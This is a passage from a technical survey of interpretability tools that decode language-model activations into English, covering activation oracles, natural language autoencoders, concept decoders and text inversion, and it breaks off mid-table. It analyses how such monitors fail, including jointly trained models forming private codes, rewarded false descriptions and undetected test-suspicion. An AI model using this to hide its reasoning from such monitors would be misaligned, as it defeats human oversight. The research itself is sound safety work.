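The input consists of a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question, for instance "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Karvonen and colleagues include the layer number because the activations come from several depths of the target but always enter the oracle at the same depth. For the open-weight models, the source depths are 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network. The trained oracles also worked on activations from 33% and 66%, depths not used in training,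 but did much worse on those from the first tenth of the network.

Injection takes place after the oracle's second layer. If $h$ is the vector already at a placeholder and $v$ is the target's activation, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. The formula shrinks or stretches $v$ to the length of $h$ and then adds it. Take two dimensions, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (8, 6)$. Their lengths are 5 and 10, so the rescaled activation is $5 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3)$, and the result is $h' = (7, 7)$. If $v$ were ten times as long, $(80, 60)$, the result would still be $(7, 7)$.

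The oracle receives only the direction of $v$, so the researcher doesn't have to tune the strength for each vector, a recurring problem with untrained decoders. Using only the direction also lets the same oracle accept other kinds of vectors, such as the difference between the activations of two models. However, any information in the activation's length is lost.

LatentQA overwrites the placeholder's vector, and Karvonen and colleagues tried that first. But during training, the vectors at the placeholders grew before they reached the point of injection, by a factor of about 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. Adding the activation with a matched length instead fixed this. Injecting at the first or second layer made little difference to the training loss for Qwen and Gemma, but for Llama the second layer gave about 10% lower loss and better results on three later tests. The Claude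 oracle differs in most of these details. It overwrites the vector at the first layer, rescales activations by a constant, reads only one middle layer of the target, and has all its weights trained instead of an adapter.

### Three kinds of training data

The open-weight oracles train on a million examples, about 65 million tokens in all.

| Task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
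| Questions about the system prompt | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset, written mostly by o1-preview |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The text itself |

For half of the system-prompt examples, the decoder receives every activation from the chosen part of the dialogue, as in LatentQA. For the other half, it receives only one to three activation vectors from near the end.

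The classification datasets cover questions such as whether a statement is true, a review is positive or a sentence is in the past tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings for each type of question, and the researchers balanced the answers between yes and no. Two-thirds of the examples contain a single activation, because the oracle can often solve the task by text inversion when it has a whole sequence. The single activation comes from a random position one to five tokens before the end. The oracle generalized poorly when the researchers always used the same position.

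In the prediction task, the oracle receives one activation or several neighbouring ones from a web page or a chat, and must predict the tokens that came just before or after. The paper's main text gives the maximum length as 20 tokens, but the appendix gives 50. The task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like from any collection of text. The oracle also can't succeed just by recovering the tokens whose activations it receives, because it has to predict different ones.

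Training an oracle takes little compute. The Qwen oracle took about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and the Llama oracle took about 90 processor-hours on the somewhat newer H200. One copy of the model can serve as both oracle and target, because switching off the adapter turns the oracle back into the target, which can then produce new activations on demand during training.

They also generated about 45,000 explanations of sparse autoencoder directions for Qwen, for roughly $1,000, and trained an oracle on questions about them. The results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

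### Is it the variety or the volume?

Karvonen and colleagues started from the untrained model, added the three kinds of data one at a time, and tested each version on tasks unlike those in training. The full mixture performed best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. The oracle trained only on LatentQA data was competitive on some tests but more sensitive to the learning rate. On one test with Gemma, it scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best, while the oracle trained on the full mixture was stable at all but the highest rate.

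Adding datasets increases both the variety and the number of examples, so this experiment cannot show which of them helped. A further comparison on Qwen partly separates them:

| Training set | Total | System prompts and classification | Nearby text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text prediction | 400,000 | 400,000 | none |
| Full mixture, reduced | 400,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| Full mixture | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

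The reduced mixture beat the set without text prediction on most measures, although the two are the same size and the reduced mixture has far fewer question-and-answer examples. The full mixture did best overall. It has the same proportions as the reduced mixture, so its advantage over that mixture must come from having more examples.

The evidence that diversity helps is less clear. The experiment swaps in only one task on one model, and predicting nearby text may just be better training than another 240,000 classification examples. To show that variety itself helps, the researchers would have to swap in several tasks of comparable quality. They acknowledge that the comparison only partly separates the two factors. It does show that more questions and answers of the same kind are not the best use of a fixed amount of training data.

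When the researchers varied the Claude oracle's learning rate, its scores on yes-or-no questions and on open questions sometimes moved in opposite directions. An oracle that gets better at one question format may therefore be getting worse at another, so no single score measures how well it reads activations.

### Any route to the right answer

In all of this training, the loss depends on the probability the decoder gives to a reference answer, not on whether that answer matches what the target model computed.

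One of the classification examples pairs the statement "The city of Paris is in Italy" with the question "Is this statement true?" and the label "No". The target may have represented the statement as false while reading it, and the decoder may have learned to read that representation. Or the decoder may have recovered "Paris" and "Italy" from the activation and used its own knowledge of geography. If both methods give "No" the same probability, they have the same loss, and training will tend to strengthen whichever is easier to learn. With a single vector from near the end of the sentence, that could well be reading the target's representation of the statement as false, if there is one. With all the vectors, recovering the sentence becomes easier.

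Because the decoder is a copy of the target, the two start with the same knowledge and will usually agree about Paris. The decoder can therefore usually answer training questions correctly from its own knowledge, and few examples distinguish this from reporting what the target represents. When the two models differ, the label can even favour the decoder's own answer over a faithful report. Suppose the target misreads a sarcastic review as praise, so its activations represent the review as positive, but the dataset labels it negative. A decoder that faithfully reports "positive" has a high loss, while one that recovers the review and recognises the sarcasm has a low one.

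The prediction task has a similar problem. Having the decoder write the preceding tokens directly trains it in text inversion. When it has to write the following tokens instead, the reference is the text's actual continuation, regardless of what the target predicted. If the target predicted "dog" and the text continues with "cat", the loss favours "cat". The target's prediction is still useful evidence about the next word, so the decoder should learn to use it to infer the text, which is different from learning to report it.

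These examples also always have an answer. When the activations do not contain enough information to answer a question, a decoder gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability over the likely answers in proportion to how often each was right in training. This would be sensible if the user saw the probabilities, but the user normally sees only one answer, often the most probable one.

The safeguards in both projects limit the shortcuts. Withholding the control stops the decoder from reading the instruction directly from the instruction's tokens, and giving the decoder single activations makes it harder to rebuild a whole text. Activation oracles can sometimes name facts stored in a target's weights but absent from its prompt, so the training produces some ability to read what the target itself has added. However, the loss does not require this ability. To require it, the training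 would have to check the decoder's words against the activation itself.

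## Tying the description to the activation: autoencoders and concept bottlenecks

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds this check by having one model describe an activation in English and a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Training compares the rebuilt vector with the original, so nobody needs to know in advance what an activation contains.

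An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then restores the input from that code. The code is usually another list of numbers, but in an NLA it is a readable text of fewer than 500 tokens.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA starts from three copies of one language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. For the three Claude models in the study, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.

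The verbalizer is the decoder. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. Unlike an activation oracle, it receives no question.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine mapping converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The two models train together to minimize

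$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ a description sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, loses any information in the length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each description is paired with its target vector. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because no correct descriptions are available to train it on. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

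Starting this process from plain copies of the target does not work well, because the verbalizer has never processed a mid-network activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a Korean history that breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude's list includes the unfinished name, the formal style and the move from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to write such a list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the list. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from this style.

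The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gains slow down, as the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

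Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related design, cycle-consistent activation oracles. The name refers to the round trip from activation to text and back. Like Anthropic's version, Chalnev's has a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on the reconstruction and a penalty for drifting. Anthropic implemented several details differently, used much larger models and tested the method as an auditing tool. Both versions reward reconstruction, so they share that reward's weaknesses.

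### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

Suppose activations had only four coordinates, and each coordinate always differed from its average by the same amount, either up or down, independently of the others.

| What the coordinate records | Distance from average | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 7 | 49 |
| Writing style | 4 | 16 |
| Grammar of the current sentence | 2 | 4 |
| Whether the target suspects a test | 1 | 1 |

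The average squared distance from the mean is 70. If the description conveys only the topic, the reconstructor gets the first coordinate right, and its best guess for each of the other three is the average. Its squared error is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, so the FVE is 1 − 21/70 = 0.7.

This NLA would score a respectable 0.700 without ever mentioning the suspicion, and mentioning it correctly would raise the score only to 0.714. Real activations do not separate so cleanly into parts, but describing something that accounts for little of the variance still earns little reward, however much it affects what the target does next.

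A score of 0.7 also makes the reconstruction sound closer to the original than it is, because the measure uses squared distances. The typical error is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ times the typical distance between an activation and the average. The score does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true, because it only compares vectors.

### From reconstruction to truth

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Concluding that the explanation must therefore be true of the activation is a further step, which requires four premises.

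1. The reconstructor learned which activation to build from the description and nowhere else.
2. The description conveyed this through the ordinary meaning of its words.
3. The words concern what the target computed, and not merely the text it read.
4. A false sentence would have made the reconstruction worse.

The design guarantees that the reconstructor depends on the description. Without it, the reconstructor could at best produce the average activation, because the general knowledge in its weights is the same for every activation. So any score above 0 must come from the description. LatentQA and activation oracles have no such guarantee.

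For each of 40 conversations, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a released reconstructor to compare the verbalizer's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description matched the activation more closely in all 320 comparisons. The descriptions therefore identify their activations very well, but this does not establish any of the other premises.

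### A private code

Two models trained together can develop conventions that nobody else shares, and the loss does not prevent this. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

To look for a less obvious code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. These changes should destroy any information carried by the order of the passages or the exact choice of words. Each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for one open checkpoint. When an uninvolved model rewrote the description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction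 from another activation's description.

Two other alterations did lower the FVE substantially. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both alterations remove information, so the drops in FVE are not evidence of a code. But the coherence result suggests that the reconstructor was using contradictory claims, which cannot all be true if read literally.

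The tests rule out a code that depends on spelling, word order or English, but the two models could still use one meaning to stand for another. If they used "formal tone" for activations with some unrelated property, a paraphrase and a French translation would both still mention a formal tone, and the reconstruction would be as good as before. One reason to doubt that this happens often is that the reconstructor starts as the early layers of the target, which already represent formality when they process text about it. Training would have to change that representation before the phrase could stand for something else.

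A stronger test for a private code would give the reconstructor descriptions written outside the pair. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe an informal attempt at this on Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools. They gave the reconstructor labels that other language models had written for sparse autoencoder directions, and the resulting vectors almost always matched the directions badly. They suspect the approach is flawed, because such a direction may lie far from the activations the reconstructor learned to produce. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against a private code.

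### Claude's idea of what a model thinks

The warm start keeps the descriptions in readable English, but it also teaches the verbalizer what a description of an activation should contain. Claude wrote the examples after reading only the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks Claude to imagine the internal processing of another language model. The examples are therefore Claude's guesses about that processing, and the verbalizer learns to present such guesses as the contents of an activation.

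Reinforcement learning can correct a guess if the correction improves the reconstruction. If it makes little difference, the penalty against drifting favours whatever the model learned in the warm start. The summaries' format, short passages under topic headings, survives training. Habits of content may also survive, such as always finding an expectation about the next word or explaining a passage by its genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, so that Claude had less opportunity to speculate about an assistant's motives, but they did not study the effect carefully.

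### Copying the input

If the verbalizer could recover the target's input text and write it out, the reconstructor could run that text through its own layers, which started as copies of the target's, and produce nearly the same activation. This text inversion would get a nearly perfect score, but a reader of the transcript would learn nothing new from it.

NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a description can't copy the full input, because it is limited to under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But the reconstructor may not need the whole text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens before the activation, instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B.

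This figure comes from a different model and is not directly comparable with the scores for Claude. It can be compared with an NLA on Qwen that receives the activations at the last 12 positions and scores about 0.8. On average, that NLA's descriptions contain a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, which reads a single position. Bazzani and Mossing do not consider the copying a major problem yet, because this NLA did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests. Still, copying this much text can produce a score that would look like successful interpretation to someone who saw only the score.

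Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All scores improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method behind the target's answer to a mathematics problem and at revealing when a piece of prose was written. A higher FVE therefore does not guarantee a more informative description. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may be losing details that help the reconstructor little and gaining ones that help it more.

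There is also evidence that verbalizers, at least for simple concepts, respond to the vector they receive and don't just recover the input text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy "king − man + woman". No text had produced the resulting vectors, so there was no input to recover. The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the one subtracted.

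### False sentences that cost little

The argument that good reconstruction implies a true description depends most on the premise that false sentences are penalized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, which supports the premise to some extent. But the effect was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false ones, and the share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training.

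False claims can survive training. In the four-coordinate example, suppose the verbalizer always comments on whether the target suspects a test and is right three times out of four. The reconstructor learns through regression to discount the comment, so its best estimate is half a unit in the stated direction (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 when the comment is right and 2.25 when it is wrong, which averages 0.75. Without the comment, the error is always 1. The verbalizer therefore gets more reward by always commenting, even though a quarter of its comments are false.

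Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more general objection. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterizes what it does. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim would change the score only if the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

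They illustrate this with the extreme case, where the characterizing words add nothing, but they have no measurements of how common it is. The deletion test cannot show this either, because it covered only claims about the input text. An activation might well contain a distinct component for softening bad news, and the right words would then be rewarded for pointing to that component. But Šekrst and Geld are right that any false description that led to the same vector would score just as high.

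*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* comes closest to measuring the problem. Besides comparing accounts of different activations, it made one claim in the verbalizer's account false and tested the edited version against the original. The reconstructor scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 cases, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance (50%). The experiment was small, used one checkpoint, and assumed that the verbalizer's own account was true, though some of its details are often false. It does show that a description can pick out its activation from all the others and still protect little against a well-chosen false detail. The edited claims were also easy cases, since anyone could check them against the conversation.

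### Changing the rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence that does not rely on the reconstruction score. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model writes the second line, mentions a rabbit several times. If the model is planning its rhyme at that point, changing the plan should change the second line.

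They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference $\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$. They then added it to the target's activation at the line break,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

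where $\alpha$ sets the strength. From $\alpha = 0.5$ upwards, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines fell apart, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a direction that affects the target predictably. This is good evidence against a purely private code, since the researchers chose the new words. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right. A vector meaning "more mouse, less rabbit" might push the next line towards mice even if the target had no plan at the line break, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may simply promote the word. Anything the two versions share also largely cancels out in the subtraction. Both versions contain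 the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic uses as an example of an invented detail, so the successful steering is not evidence for or against that detail.

A stricter test replaces the target's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. In Opus 4.6, this did not change the rhyme. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, and the rebuilt vector is imperfect. Earlier work had located the layer involved in planning in Claude Haiku 3.5, and direct replacement using an NLA trained at that layer consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer therefore seems to explain at least part of the failure in Opus 4.6.

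Another edit avoids the worry that steering merely promotes a word. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit mentioned no particular number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the target's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. They accept that the state affects the choice, but think it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of output. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public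 interface.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Another way to tie a decoder to the activation is to restrict what it receives. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this by putting a small encoder between the target and the decoder. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which they call concepts. For each activation $a$ it calculates how strongly every concept is present, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

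$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

For example, if there are five concepts and the encoder keeps only the two largest strengths, then 0.1, 3.0, 0.4, 2.2 and −1 become 0, 3.0, 0, 2.2 and 0. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns these strengths back into a vector, and the decoder receives that vector and a question, but not the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it cannot select concepts that would support a particular answer.

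Huang and colleagues built this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages of web text. The target reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations at the last 16 of these, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about its user. They kept only dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption it was supposed to have made. These labels therefore depend partly on the target's behaviour, which is an improvement on the LatentQA labels.

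The restriction lets a researcher check whether any of the active concepts support a surprising statement from the decoder. Each concept has a description, which an automated procedure wrote from the texts that activate the concept most. An NLA doesn't allow this check, because its verbalizer reads the full activation and nobody can tell which part of it led to a given sentence.

In one test, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, while the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the active concepts included one whose description mentions legal or formal contexts. This supports the decoder's answer only weakly, because that description also covers full stops and references to future events. We would need to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests. Even if the activation does represent legal concerns,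 they may not be the reason for the refusal.

A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. That intervention confirms that dates contribute to the error, which the decoder's answers and the list of concepts could not establish.

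The concept descriptions can be hard to use. For a user whom Llama took to be male, two of the relevant concepts were the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis". The decoder had apparently learned that these names indicate a man, but a person reading the list has to work that out. Limiting each token to 16 active concepts does not by itself prevent the decoder from recovering the input. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, enough in principle to encode 11 tokens of Llama's vocabulary, even before counting the concepts' strengths. A linear encoder cannot use all of that capacity.

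The bottleneck can also discard information that the decoder needs. With enough training data, the system matched a LatentQA decoder on questions about a user's age and gender. It was also tested on a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. When the jailbreak disguised a harmful request as a dream, the system recognized the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. But removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the system's success on a more complicated jailbreak, and gave the best results at revealing that the target had used a secret hint. Huang and colleagues found that more training data narrowed such gaps.

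An NLA tests its finished description against the activation, but the test only measures how well the description as a whole can be used to reconstruct the vector. A Predictive Concept Decoder doesn't test its answer this way. Its encoder controls what information the decoder receives, but the decoder can still combine "Jeff" with what it learned about names in training, turn a legal concept into a story about liability, or invent a detail that none of the 16 concepts supports.

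## When the decoder recovers the input text

Suppose a target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and a researcher asks the decoder for the country's official currency. The decoder could rebuild the phrase from the activations and use general knowledge to infer the currency from "New Zealand". This is text inversion, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the publicly released activation oracles to it. How much it matters depends on what someone who already has the text could still learn from the activations.

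### What an activation can add to the text

For fixed weights, an activation $h$ is computed from the input text $x$, so anyone with the text, the weights and enough computing power can reproduce it. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that $h$ cannot carry more information about anything than $x$ does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, an older language model, and concluded that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

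What the activation can add is information about the target's weights and processing, including facts that the weights absorbed in training. Li and colleagues define privileged information only in words. The formula here is not theirs, though it uses a standard quantity, conditional mutual information. Treat the weights as unknown, since nobody can read facts off billions of numbers, and let $Y$ be the answer to a question. The activation then adds

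$$I(Y; h \mid x) = U(Y \mid x) - U(Y \mid x, h),$$

where $U$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, for an ideal reader who has general knowledge and whatever stands after the bar.

In the earlier example of Maria Silva's favourite food, if four foods are equally likely, a reader who sees only "My name is Maria Silva" has an uncertainty of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the activations always identify the food, they add 2 bits. If they always narrow it to two equally likely foods, they add 1 bit, and if the target never retrieves the food, they add nothing.

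With New Zealand's currency, the ideal reader has no uncertainty left after reading the text. Further evidence cannot raise the average uncertainty, and uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so

$$I(Y; h \mid x) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

The same is true of every question whose answer follows from the text and general knowledge, however much the activation contains.

Whether the activation adds information therefore depends on the question. If the target's input is "17 × 24", the product is 408 whatever the target does, so the activation adds nothing to the answer. But whether the target has computed the product by layer 15 depends on its weights, and an activation could provide information about that.

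Li and colleagues' definition also excludes anything that prompting the target would reveal. If $b$ stands for the target's replies to ordinary prompts, the stricter quantity is $I(Y; h \mid x, b)$. This is zero for Maria Silva's food if the target's replies identify the food. It is also zero whenever the input text determines the answer, so a researcher can reject a benchmark as a test of privileged reading by looking at the text alone.

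A real decoder may fail to extract information that its input contains. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is of little use to somebody without the key. The target's computation can likewise make a fact easier for a decoder to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data-processing inequality no longer holds when information is defined relative to a reader with limited data.

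Hewitt and colleagues measure this usable information by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activation, then subtracting the first probe's score from the second's. For a decoder, the baseline would be the input text. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also divides such a gain by the headroom, which is how much more the full input determines than the baseline does, and is zero when the baseline is the full input.

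### How much of the text survives

In principle, the activation at the last token preserves all of the input text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The squared distance between the two activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing on it. It can't be zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. So a randomly initialised model almost surely separates them, and the proof shows that gradient descent does not move the weights onto the thin set.

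A search of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, found no two prompts with identical activations. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.129 apart, far above the threshold of one millionth for counting them as identical.

A single vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, but this doesn't provide a practical way to recover the text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible only if someone can find a working inversion function in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the target's weights and the activations at every position in a layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds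 per prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for inverting a single final vector to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attack GPT-2's last layer differently, by gradually adjusting a stand-in input until it reproduces that layer's activations. They conclude that these activations are as sensitive as the original text, so anyone who stores them should protect them the same way.

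A decoder has to recover the text using skills it learned in training, rather than by running a search like this. Most of the training examples for activation oracles require them to recover nearby text. In an online discussion of the method, a member of the Karvonen team explains that this task is trivial for a model that is given the text, but difficult, and therefore useful as training, for a model that is given only activations. The same skill makes the oracle's test scores harder to interpret.

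### A model that sees only the text

Li and colleagues tested whether decoders need activations at all to solve a standard benchmark. They used six of the fact-extraction tasks on which *Patchscopes* and *LatentQA* had reported results. In each task, the target reads a phrase about a subject such as a country or an athlete, and the decoder completes a statement such as "The official currency of x". The tasks range in size from 36 examples (the country a food comes from) to 1,344 (an athlete's position).

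For the comparison, they gave the phrase and the question directly to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. They scored every method in the usual way, by looking for the right word in the first 20 tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the decoders' scores averaged over activations from layers 1 to 15:

| Fact | Text only | LatentQA-trained decoder | Patchscopes |
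|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Country of a food | 58% | 45% | 21% |
| Position of an athlete | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Sport of an athlete | 76% | 84% | 73% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 32% |
| Constellation of a star | 43% | 41% | 28% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 38% |

The text-only model matches the trained decoder on average and easily beats Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder, the text-only model averaged 68%, compared with 61% for the trained decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

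The trained Llama decoder did significantly better than the text-only model on the two athlete tasks. This can't be due to facts stored only in the target, because the target and the text-only model are copies of the same model. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary chat models often give long answers that may not reach the point within 20 tokens, while a LatentQA decoder is trained to answer briefly. That could explain the difference, but they did not test it on these two tasks. The advantage on sports also did not recur with Ministral, where the text-only model scored 83% and the decoder 78%.

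The match also depends on their rerun of the LatentQA method. The figures Pan and colleagues had published for the same six tasks average about 70%, six points above the text-only score. Even if the higher figure is right, the benchmark does not test for privileged information. A person's sport or a country's currency follows from the phrase and general knowledge, so $I(Y; h \mid x)$ is zero. The decoder could score higher because it answers in a more convenient format, or because the target's processing made a fact easier to state.

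A decoder that has the knowledge to answer a question can still fail to get usable information out of another model's activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks. It named none of the currencies, although it got 85% of them right when it could read the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might help.

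### Answering from a reconstruction

The text-only test gives the answering model a perfect copy of the input, which a decoder never receives. To find out whether the activations contain enough of the text to make inversion a realistic explanation, Li and colleagues separated the two steps that a decoder might be combining:

1. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, to write out the target's input from its layer-15 activations.
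2. They used the inverter to reconstruct the phrases in the fact-extraction tasks, which it had not seen in training.
3. They gave each reconstruction and the matching question to a plain Llama, which received no activations.

The wording of the reconstruction could in theory carry information about the target's processing. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the inverter was trained only to reproduce the text exactly.

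Given the activations at all positions, the inverter recovered the text almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original. For example, it exactly reproduced "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." Given the reconstructed text, the plain model averaged 64%, the same as with the original text, while the LatentQA decoder averaged 61% when it read only layer 15. An inverter for layer 7 led to nearly the same results.

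Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better than the decoders when both use a single layer. Their figures contradict this for the athlete tasks, where the LatentQA decoder scored 68% on positions and 83% on sports, against 58% and 76% for answers from reconstructed text. The decoder had also scored higher than answers from the original text on these tasks, so poor reconstruction is probably not the cause. A habit of giving short answers doesn't explain the gap well either. The researchers also trained a Llama on LatentQA with text in place of activations, and it scored only 39% on sports when it answered from the reconstructions.

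Inverting a single activation is much harder. Patchscopes reads one vector, so Li and colleagues trained inverters to work from the last token's activation alone. BLEU fell to 13 with T5-Base, a small model that reads a whole input before writing its output, and to 6 with Llama. The T5 reconstructions kept the structure of the sentence but changed the details:

| Subject of the phrase | Detail in the original | Detail in the reconstruction |
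|---|---|---|
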